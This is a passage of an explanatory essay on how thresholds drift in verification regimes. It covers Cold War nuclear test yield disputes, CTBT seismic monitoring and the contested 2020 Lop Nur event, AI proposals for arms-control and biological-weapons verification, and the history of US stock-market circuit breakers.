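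The Reagan administration inherited the low figure and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of violations. Its March 1987 report to Congress said that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. Meanwhile, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government raised the correction in its formula several times in a decade as evidence accumulated, and each increase lowered the estimated yields of tests conducted years earlier.

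### The case against the correction

Critics of the treaty saw the 1977 correction as an excuse. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union directly. It quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saying that the Americans had "normalized our criteria for detection" to keep Soviet tests within the limit.

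This fails as an account of the physics. LONGSHOT had exposed the problem twelve years earlier, and Defense Department researchers had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s. The evidence also supported a larger correction, which an administration that wanted to make the violations disappear could have chosen. With 0.2, some Soviet tests were still estimated to be above the limit. The politics are harder to judge, because the government never explained why it chose that figure, and a correct adjustment can also be politically convenient.

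The Heritage Foundation had a better argument, which did not depend on Nevada. Waves from two tests at the same Soviet site pass through the same rock, so the bias cancels when analysts compare them. From 1978, the largest tests in Kazakhstan were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests had been at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones must have been at about 300. The later tests could have complied only if the Soviet Union had spent its first two years under the treaty testing at no more than about half the permitted yield, which the foundation found incredible.

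The increase was real, but comparing tests shows only their relative size. Inferring a violation requires assuming that Soviet designers used the full 150-kiloton allowance from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the pattern at the Kazakh site had been similar in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may later have moved its big tests there from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The second explanation fits the record, since all the large Soviet tests before 1976 were at Novaya Zemlya.

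Surface waves offered a way to check the actual yields. They travel along the outside of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada, so one formula works for hard rock almost anywhere. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that applying the Nevada formula to P waves gave yields three to four times as large as those from surface waves. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes also found a large bias between the sites in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). They put the seven biggest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 at close to 150 kilotons each. According to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, people who alleged cheating had claimed between 260 and 800 kilotons.

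Surface-wave measurements did not completely rule out Soviet violations. An explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts the waves. Even with a generous correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests in Kazakhstan. They thought the formula might be slightly off or the true bias even larger, but they allowed that each test might have been somewhat over the limit. Estimates of 300 kilotons had become very hard to defend, though an estimate of 165 was still defensible.

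### Reading above the limit without breaking it

By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment could show that few Soviet tests supported the accusation. Of more than 200 conducted since the treaty was signed, about 10 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and only if the analyst used a bias correction below 0.35. When the office applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit.

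A country can comply with the limit and still have tests measured above 150 kilotons. Repeated measurements of the same yield scatter around the true value, so if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the formula has no bias, about half of the estimates will be above 150. Seismologists describe this scatter with a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time.

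| Factor | How analysts can achieve it | Where 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | P waves alone, uncalibrated site | 75 to 300 kt |
| 1.5 | P waves combined with other wave types, uncalibrated site | 100 to 225 kt |
| 1.3 | Combined wave types, calibrated site | 115 to 195 kt |

Combining methods helps because their random errors partly cancel. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2 to the power of 1/√3, or about 1.5. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the readings share.

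A reading of 151 kilotons was therefore poor grounds for an accusation. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2, a country that tested twenty bombs at exactly the limit would have a better than 90% chance of at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a 55 mph speed limit. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 mph, which corresponds to 160 kilotons, but write a ticket above 65 mph. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred. The treaty included no such margin, so each administration could decide for itself how far above the limit an estimate had to be to count as a violation.

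Officials also misdescribed the scatter in yield estimates. In early 1987 a Defense Department witness told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons may have, "with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening twice in a row was about 1 in 1,600. A country that cheated could not control the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test was just as likely to be estimated at above 600. It could have cheated safely only if the estimates were consistently too low.

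The standard of proof changed as well. In 1974 the US government considered yield estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 good enough to verify the treaty, and at that time it defined the factor more loosely, at 90% confidence. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, even though its seismologists had become better at estimating yields. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed that officials chose 1.3 because it was the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, a new on-site method they favoured. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX for its limitations, because it could not detect secret tests and working on it took time away from a comprehensive test ban. His testimony is more persuasive because he did not want such a ban, unlike van der Vink and Paine, who quote him.

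### Calibrating the test sites

The cure for a disputed conversion rule is to measure something whose true size is known. If both sides accept that a particular explosion had a yield of 120 kilotons, and distant stations record it at magnitude 6.12, then with *b* at 0.8 the constant for that site is

*a* = 6.12 − 0.8 × log 120 = 4.46.

The yield calculation no longer uses the Nevada formula. The new constant also applies to old records, so a magnitude 6.20 explosion from years earlier is now estimated at about 150 kilotons, compared with 630 under the old formula.

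The treaty's original protocol required an exchange of yield data from two tests in each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, so the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. The Heritage Foundation had objected that Moscow could supply false yields, and many technical experts agreed that unverified figures had doubtful value.

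CORRTEX avoided that objection by letting each side take its own measurement. A crew lowers an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. This method still needs a conversion rule, although officials called it a direct measurement. For an American explosion in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, using 4.5 milliseconds of data gives an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while using 3.7 milliseconds gives 60. Analysts need experience of the particular rock to know which interval to use.

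In 1988 each country invited the other to measure one of its tests. The Americans' preferred instrument, CORRTEX, put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, according to the Washington Post. Soviet seismologists got 140 using distant measurements, a method Washington called inadequate. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, which was reasonable for a method with a 30% margin, though it had been less lenient with Soviet readings.

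The test in Kazakhstan that September provided the best check on the critics' case. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, applied their existing calibration curves and estimated 113 kilotons. The New York Times reported that the American and Soviet teams on the site had measured 115 and 122. If the big Soviet tests after 1978 had been twice as large as such curves implied, the teams should have measured about 230. Both governments kept the official figures secret, so the comparison rests on a newspaper report, but a later study supports it. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived a formula for the site without using the yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989, and those yields were very close to its predictions.

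In February 1990 the Bush administration softened its language from "likely" violations to a statement that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had access to the classified estimates, published *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990). The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation but could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had committed a few slight violations, for which it saw no clear military reason. The critics had been wrong about tests at twice the limit but right that the original arrangements could not settle the question. The committee considered this sufficient reason to have negotiated stricter arrangements.

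Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had signed those new terms on 1 June 1990. They allow on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and, for tests above 50, on-site yield measurements and seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected these thresholds to be harder to monitor than the old limit, because a country might disguise the size of a lawful test to keep foreign inspectors away. The full Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

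## Automatic detection of banned nuclear tests, and AI proposals for treaty monitoring

Under the 150-kiloton limit, analysts argued about how large a test had been. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size, so analysts now argue about whether a test took place. That is harder to settle from a distance, because very small explosions are difficult to distinguish from small earthquakes and mining blasts.

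The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It has 178 ratifications, but it requires ratification by 44 specific countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a monitoring network anyway, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified (CTBTO, 2026). The network detects waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material.

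### How a tremor gets into the bulletin

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the data centre in Vienna processes seismic recordings. Software calculates the average size of the signal over a short time window and divides it by the average over a long one. When this ratio reaches a preset threshold, the software classifies the signal as an arriving wave.

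Suppose the threshold is 3. On a calm day the background averages 2 units, and a passing wave raises the short-term average to 8. The ratio is 4, so the software declares an arrival. On a stormy day the background averages 4, and the same wave raises the short-term average to about 9. The ratio is now a little over 2, so the software records nothing. The smallest explosion that the software detects therefore changes with the weather, even when the settings stay the same.

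The ratio does not measure the shape of the wave, so it works on any kind of signal but cannot distinguish an explosion from a passing lorry. Filters remove some of the noise. Many stations also use arrays of seismometers, because noise partly cancels when the software adds the recordings together. In principle, an array of 16 instruments can detect signals a quarter the size of the smallest that a single instrument can detect, though the real gain is smaller.

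In the next step, association, the software turns the list of arrivals into a list of events by searching for a place, time and magnitude that would explain arrivals at several stations. Many of these events never happened. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) studies data from a sparse global network with an automatic bulletin and a reviewed one, and experts had rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. One reason is that association considers only the stations that detected something. Arrivals at three stations may fit an event that a fourth station should also have recorded, and the lack of a detection at the fourth is good evidence that the event is not real.

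Analysts in Vienna then review the automatic list, correcting some events, discarding others and adding ones the software missed. Only about 60% of the events in their final bulletin were on the automatic list.

The last step is screening, which sets aside events that look natural or non-nuclear. Justice Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation* reproduces an annex to the treaty's protocol that lists the characteristics to use. One is depth, since nobody can put a bomb 50 kilometres underground. Another is the relative strength of different types of seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and makes strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slide past each other, makes stronger shear and surface waves. Screening can clear an event but cannot show that it was a nuclear test. Small events often remain unexplained because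 their surface waves are too weak to measure.

Member states, not the organisation, decide whether an alarm from the network means that someone has broken the treaty. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to them and makes no provision for calculating yields. The treaty also provides ways to follow up an alarm, such as formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections, but nobody can use these until it enters into force.

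### What counts as zero

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "explosion". The United States reads the ban as a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases.

In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction is subcritical and dies out if *k* is below 1, and is supercritical and grows if *k* is above 1. Weapons laboratories may compress plutonium with conventional explosives as long as the reaction stays subcritical. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, the United States has done this 34 times since 1992, and each experiment released fission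 energy comparable to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because the standard limits *k* rather than energy. In a subcritical reaction with constant *k*, one initial split leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *k*) splits,

which is 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1.01 but the material flies apart after 50 generations, the average total is about 66. The banned experiment releases less energy than the permitted one, and no distant seismometer could detect either.

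Experts disagree about how widely governments share the American reading. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, reply in effect that there is no agreed definition, and that governments chose not to set one because the line is so hard to draw. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR (*The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*, 2026) that Russia and China may believe the treaty permits small chain reactions, provided the explosion isn't too big. An understanding among negotiators is some evidence of what a treaty means, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure. Two governments could also run the same experiment and reach different conclusions about whether they had broken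 the treaty.

*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) explores a technical remedy, estimating very small yields from gamma rays. Rock absorbs gamma rays, so the instruments would have to be close to the experiment, and the host country would have to let them in.

Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States insists on testing, governments could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. This would bring the rule closer to what the network can detect, but it would also bring back a numerical limit and the arguments about conversion rules that accompanied the last one. Designers would not always stay below the limit, either. In 1957 an American safety test that should have had almost no yield produced 500 tons and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada test site.

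### The events of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by decoupling. Decoupling means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, so that much of the energy doesn't reach the rock and the explosion looks far smaller from a distance.

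Floyd (2026) responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. He said the network could detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, and more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

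On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time. The organisation said in a new statement that day that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so it could not assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone".

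Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd first reported no event indicative of an explosion and then, eleven days later, reported two events of unknown cause. This may be partly because DiNanno's speech gave a date and Yeaw gave a minute, and a faint signal is easier to find when analysts know when to look. Floyd also described the network differently, as capable of "detecting" explosions of 500 tonnes on 6 February and of "identifying" them on 17 February. "Identifying" is accurate, since the network had plainly detected something much smaller. The earlier wording made it easy to assume that no test had occurred because none had been identified. Floyd (2026) told the Geneva conference on 23 February, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them.

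China did not change its answer. On 25 February, a reporter asked about the two events, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" without mentioning them, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026).

Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, which found the signal independently, was much less sure. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's verification work, said he could neither confirm nor deny a test. Associated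 Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that by 23 February Yeaw himself was calling it a "probable explosion".

SWP's paper goes further than the seismologists by describing the two events as explosions and treating the 12-second gap as a sign that the cavity collapsed after the blast. But the organisation's published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, and an explosion cannot make a cavity collapse that far away. The coordinates may well be wrong, since NORSAR says that nobody can fix the location precisely. This uncertainty undermines both the collapse theory and the best objection to it.

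The size of the event is just as uncertain. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes, assuming no decoupling, and the American estimate is about 10 tonnes. To estimate the true yield, an analyst has to multiply these figures by a decoupling factor, which depends on a cavity that nobody outside China has seen.

| Assumed setting | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield if the signal looks like 3 tonnes | True yield if it looks like 15 tonnes |
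|---|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3 t | 15 t |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 30 t | 75 to 150 t |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 120 t | 300 to 600 t |
| Salt dome, best case on record | 70 times | 210 t | 1,050 t |

The highest figure is 350 times the lowest, whereas in the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, the choice of bias correction changed the estimates by a factor of three or four. The geological evidence rules out little of this range. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, which would make the bottom row unlikely.

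SWP's paper uses the third row to get a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes from the American estimate. It argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are less powerful. This argument is nearly circular, because the yield is large only if China decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was a nuclear test. Without the cavity, a chemical explosion of a few tons could have made the signal, the independent analyst Christopher Wright told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

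Other kinds of evidence have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 2020 with images from three days after the alleged test and saw no significant change, but Lop Nur is large and a test could have been elsewhere. The United States has not announced finding any radioactive traces. It may have secret intelligence, though Yeaw declined to say whether it did. As the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science, China could probably settle the matter with data from its own dense network of seismometers, which it largely keeps from foreigners.

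In August 2026 SWP could still find no conclusive independent verification of the American yield estimate. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion. Such an experiment can show what a known explosion in a known tunnel looks like from a distance, but it can't establish what was in the ground at Lop Nur in 2020.

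### Thirty more candidates

Kitov tried to get more out of the existing recordings with waveform cross-correlation, which compares incoming signals with stored recordings of earlier events. Waves from nearly the same place travel through the same rock and arrive with nearly the same shape, so the software can recognise a signal too weak to stand out by size. Kitov says the method can lower the detection threshold by an order of magnitude. It needs a recording of an earlier event close by to serve as a template, which a tunnel in a region with no recorded events would not have. Old test sites have many such recordings, and Liang cites a 2020 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory that says templates could reveal new explosions of a few tons there.

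Kitov searched data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for a region of western China and its surroundings, about 750 kilometres on each side. The official bulletin listed one event there, of magnitude 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a test. The new method produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June.

Most of the 30 candidates were probably industrial. Twenty occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which is afternoon and evening in the region, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. Earthquakes happen at any hour, so this clustering suggests blasting at open-pit mines during working hours. The timing is reasonable evidence about the group but weak evidence for ruling out a test in any single case, because a government that wanted to hide one could fire it while the mines were blasting. The disputed signal, at 9:18, falls within the same hours.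 Kitov does not match any of the 30 to it, and analysts have not reviewed the candidates.

A more sensitive detector usually adds doubtful events faster than it resolves them. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and the newly detected events are the faintest and are recorded at the fewest stations. At the rate Kitov found, his region alone would yield about 3,600 candidates a year. If one of them were a nuclear test and a classifier correctly cleared 99% of the rest, about 36 non-nuclear events would remain unresolved along with the test.

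The data centre had this problem well before 2020. *International Data Centre* (2012) compares the official bulletin with one made by cross-correlation, which contained about 5,000 automatic events, far too many for analysts to check. They reviewed a sample of 109 and built 38 valid events that the official bulletin lacked, but almost twice as many candidates did not hold up.

Cross-correlation can also turn one explosion into several events. Templates from different North Korean tests all respond to the same new explosion there, so the software can form five rival versions of it. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes how the program then keeps only the version with the greatest statistical weight. Nobody is likely to dispute that choice for a large explosion, but for a faint signal it may determine whether the program locates the event at a test site or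 a mine.

Machine learning could take over some of the analysts' work. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores* trains a classifier to predict which automatic events the experts will keep, counting a station's failure to detect an event as evidence. Unlike most proposals for AI in arms control, it has plenty of labelled examples. But the labels record what analysts decided. If they wrongly discarded a faint but real event, the classifier learns to discard others like it, and the analysts then see fewer of the cases that might have revealed their mistake.

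### Satellites in place of inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors check them at their bases. It expired in February 2026, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing has replaced it. Because relations are too poor for inspections, some analysts want to rely on remote monitoring instead. Matt Korda and Igor Morić of the Federation of American Scientists, for example, propose that satellites and other remote sensors do much of the inspectors' work, with the observed country's cooperation. AI would help search the images.

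Such a system would mainly have to recognise types of object, such as a missile launcher or a bomber, and notice changes at a site from one image to the next. To learn this, it would need many labelled pictures of each weapon, taken from different angles and in different seasons. Ideally it would also have pictures of decoys and camouflaged launchers, but their owners have no reason to provide them.

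Some things would stay hidden even with better software. The arms control treaties of 1972 relied on satellites and other intelligence methods, and they limited things that are hard to hide, such as missile silos and interceptor sites. On-site inspections came with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Satellite images can show how many missiles are in the open, but not how many warheads are under each nose cone. A treaty that relied on images alone would have to limit launchers as a proxy for warheads, and either side could then add warheads to its existing missiles without any visible change. This could happen, since Yeaw said in February that the Pentagon was considering whether to put more nuclear weapons on its missiles, bombers and submarines.

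### AI and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a verification system, and the last major attempt to negotiate one failed in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The government has published few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that such a system could compare the reports that members voluntarily exchange each year with public records such as budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It would then flag gaps and sudden changes. An analyst might want to know, for instance, why a laboratory that usually publishes a lot on a dangerous pathogen suddenly stopped. Separately, AI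 could screen orders for synthetic DNA and hold back sequences that look harmful even though they match nothing on the lists of known agents.

None of these flags is in itself a violation. A laboratory may stop publishing because its director retired, for example. The convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture in the same fermenter can be lawful in a vaccine programme and unlawful in a weapons programme. Under Kaplow's distinction, the ban is a standard, and it depends mainly on purpose, which no sensor records.

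Training data are also scarce. Seismologists can learn from more than 2,000 past nuclear explosions, but historians know of only a handful of secret biological weapons programmes, most of them decades old. A system could therefore learn what is unusual much more easily than what is illegal. Even the record of ordinary behaviour is incomplete. In 2025, 113 countries submitted annual reports, but 74 restricted access to theirs, leaving 39 that a system trained on public data could use. The system would find most of its anomalies in countries that publish many records, and a government that noticed this would have a reason to publish less.

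Partly for these reasons, a proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review would make AI a support tool and not "an automated arbiter". Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, likewise conclude that AI cannot replace human judgement on whether a country has complied. Governments are unlikely to accept an accusation from a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect, especially if a rival runs it. Someone could also feed the system false records. Under the Georgetown proposal, the system would give reasons for every flag, and the country would have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, members could use the convention's existing consultations. Mayhew and colleagues give another reason to begin privately. In their account of earlier treaties, compliance disputes became much harder to resolve once they were public and governments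 had taken fixed positions.

Governments can treat a machine's output as a ruling even when its role is only advisory. The test-ban network has no power to judge anyone, and human analysts review its bulletin before states see it. China's ambassador still took only five days to present the network's failure to identify a test as proof that none had taken place.

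## Stock market circuit breakers and their changing thresholds

The United States adopted a market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all share trading when prices fall steeply, in response to the crash of 19 October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% that day, and the exchanges' systems could not handle the selling. Regulators wanted to replace chaotic stoppages with a planned one and give traders time to assess the situation. Triggering a circuit breaker does not mean that anyone has committed a violation, but its threshold has also drifted, at first because share prices rose while the number in the rule stayed the same.

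### The present American rule

The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its closing value on the previous trading day. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. From 3:25, only a 20% fall stops trading, to allow an orderly close at 4:00. An order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the exchanges, made the rule permanent after a decade as a pilot (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022).

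Most of the process is automatic. A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index every second, and a central data service alerts the exchanges when it crosses a threshold. But during the halts of March 2020, staff at the futures exchange in Chicago learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges produced at the regulator's request. The report also called the index a "single point of failure" because no independent organisation could take over the calculation.

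### How 250 points came to mean less

The first American breaker, in October 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close and for two hours if it fell 400. The Dow was at about 2,100 when the breaker began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*, so 250 points was a fall of about 12%.

The breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997. By then the exchanges had raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but the previous close was 7,715, so the limits equalled falls of only 4.5% and 7.1%. To keep the first limit at 12%, the exchanges would have had to set it at about 925 points.

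| Date | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) | None |
| October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) | None |
| April 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Rule approved in 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators, recalled that in 1988 it had expected quarterly reviews to keep the limits near 12% and 20%. But the exchanges did not change the limits until January 1997.

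On the day of the 1997 halts, the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading for half an hour. By 3:30, 24 minutes after trading resumed, it was down 550 points. This triggered an hour-long halt, which closed the market early. The breaker had worked correctly, but the halts were a false alarm. Regulators found none of the distress that the breaker was meant for. Firms had enough cash, orders were going through, and most traders spent the first halt waiting for it to end. The Dow had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945.

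A less famous New York Stock Exchange rule, the "collar," drifted even further. It restricted index arbitrage, in which traders profit from small gaps between the price of index futures and the prices of the shares in the index. The collar applied whenever the Dow moved 50 points from the previous close, which was about 2.5% in early 1988. The exchange's original proposal let it adjust the number to preserve that percentage, but it never did. By early 1998, 50 points was little more than 0.6%. The collar, designed for unusual days, became routine: it took effect nine times in 1993, but more than once per trading day on average by 1997. Any fixed threshold in a fast-changing field can drift in this way, including the limits on computing power in some AI rules.

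### Revising a rule that accuses no one

Circuit breaker thresholds ought to be easy to revise, because triggering one doesn't imply that anyone broke a rule, and raising one embarrasses hardly anyone. After the 1997 halt, the exchanges had new thresholds in place within six months, and when the SEC asked for views on the permanent rule of 2022, it received no comments. By contrast, when the US government raised its correction for Soviet nuclear tests, it weakened accusations that it had made in public.

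Before the halt, though, revision was slow. Regulators urged the exchanges to raise the limits in July and October 1996. The exchanges raised them in January 1997, but to levels that the SEC still considered too low. Any change had to suit the stock, options and futures exchanges and two regulators, and few people had a pressing reason to want one, because the market-wide breaker had never stopped anyone from trading until October 1997. By contrast, a driver wrongly charged with speeding has a reason to complain, and one such challenge exposed the fault in England's motorway cameras.

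Complaints do not guarantee a revision either. Traders complained about the collar, which interfered with their business almost every day, but it was still at 50 points in 1998. A threshold is easier to change when no one is accused of crossing it, but someone still has to be responsible for checking it. The 2022 rule gives that job to the exchanges, which must report to the regulator within six months of any halt and review the breaker after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped.

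### Percentages and the flash crash

In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point limits with percentage limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, which they converted into points each quarter. The thresholds now kept up with share prices, but trading had also become much faster. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent. The circuit breaker did not halt trading because the fall had not reached 10%.

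Even a 10% drop would not have triggered the first halt during the flash crash, because the 1998 rule did not apply that halt after 2:30 p.m. Regulators had set the cutoff to prevent another early close like the one in 1997, which followed an unnecessary halt.

The changes approved in 2012 lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, moved the cut-off to 3:25 and shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes. They also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and required daily recalculation. The MWCB Working Group wrote that the industry had, in effect, decided to "split the difference" between thresholds that had proved too low and ones that had proved too high. Regulators and exchanges have chosen each set of numbers mainly in response to problems with the previous one, and the Working Group conceded that nobody can set them with "surgical precision".

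### Four halts in March 2020

The new thresholds got their first use as the coronavirus spread.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges carried out their study with six advisers from banks, fund managers and trading firms. They compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the rest of the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May. They looked at how many shares changed hands in the auctions that reopen trading, how many were on offer at the best price, and how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next.

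The halts went well mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January. Quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed, and the study concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

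The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Prices usually move most just after the market opens and settle during the morning, so they might have become steadier anyway. Three of the halts came so early that there was almost no earlier trading for comparison, and some shares' prices moved more after a halt than before it. The SEC has the stronger argument, since a study of four days, all chosen because prices had collapsed, cannot show what would have happened without a halt.

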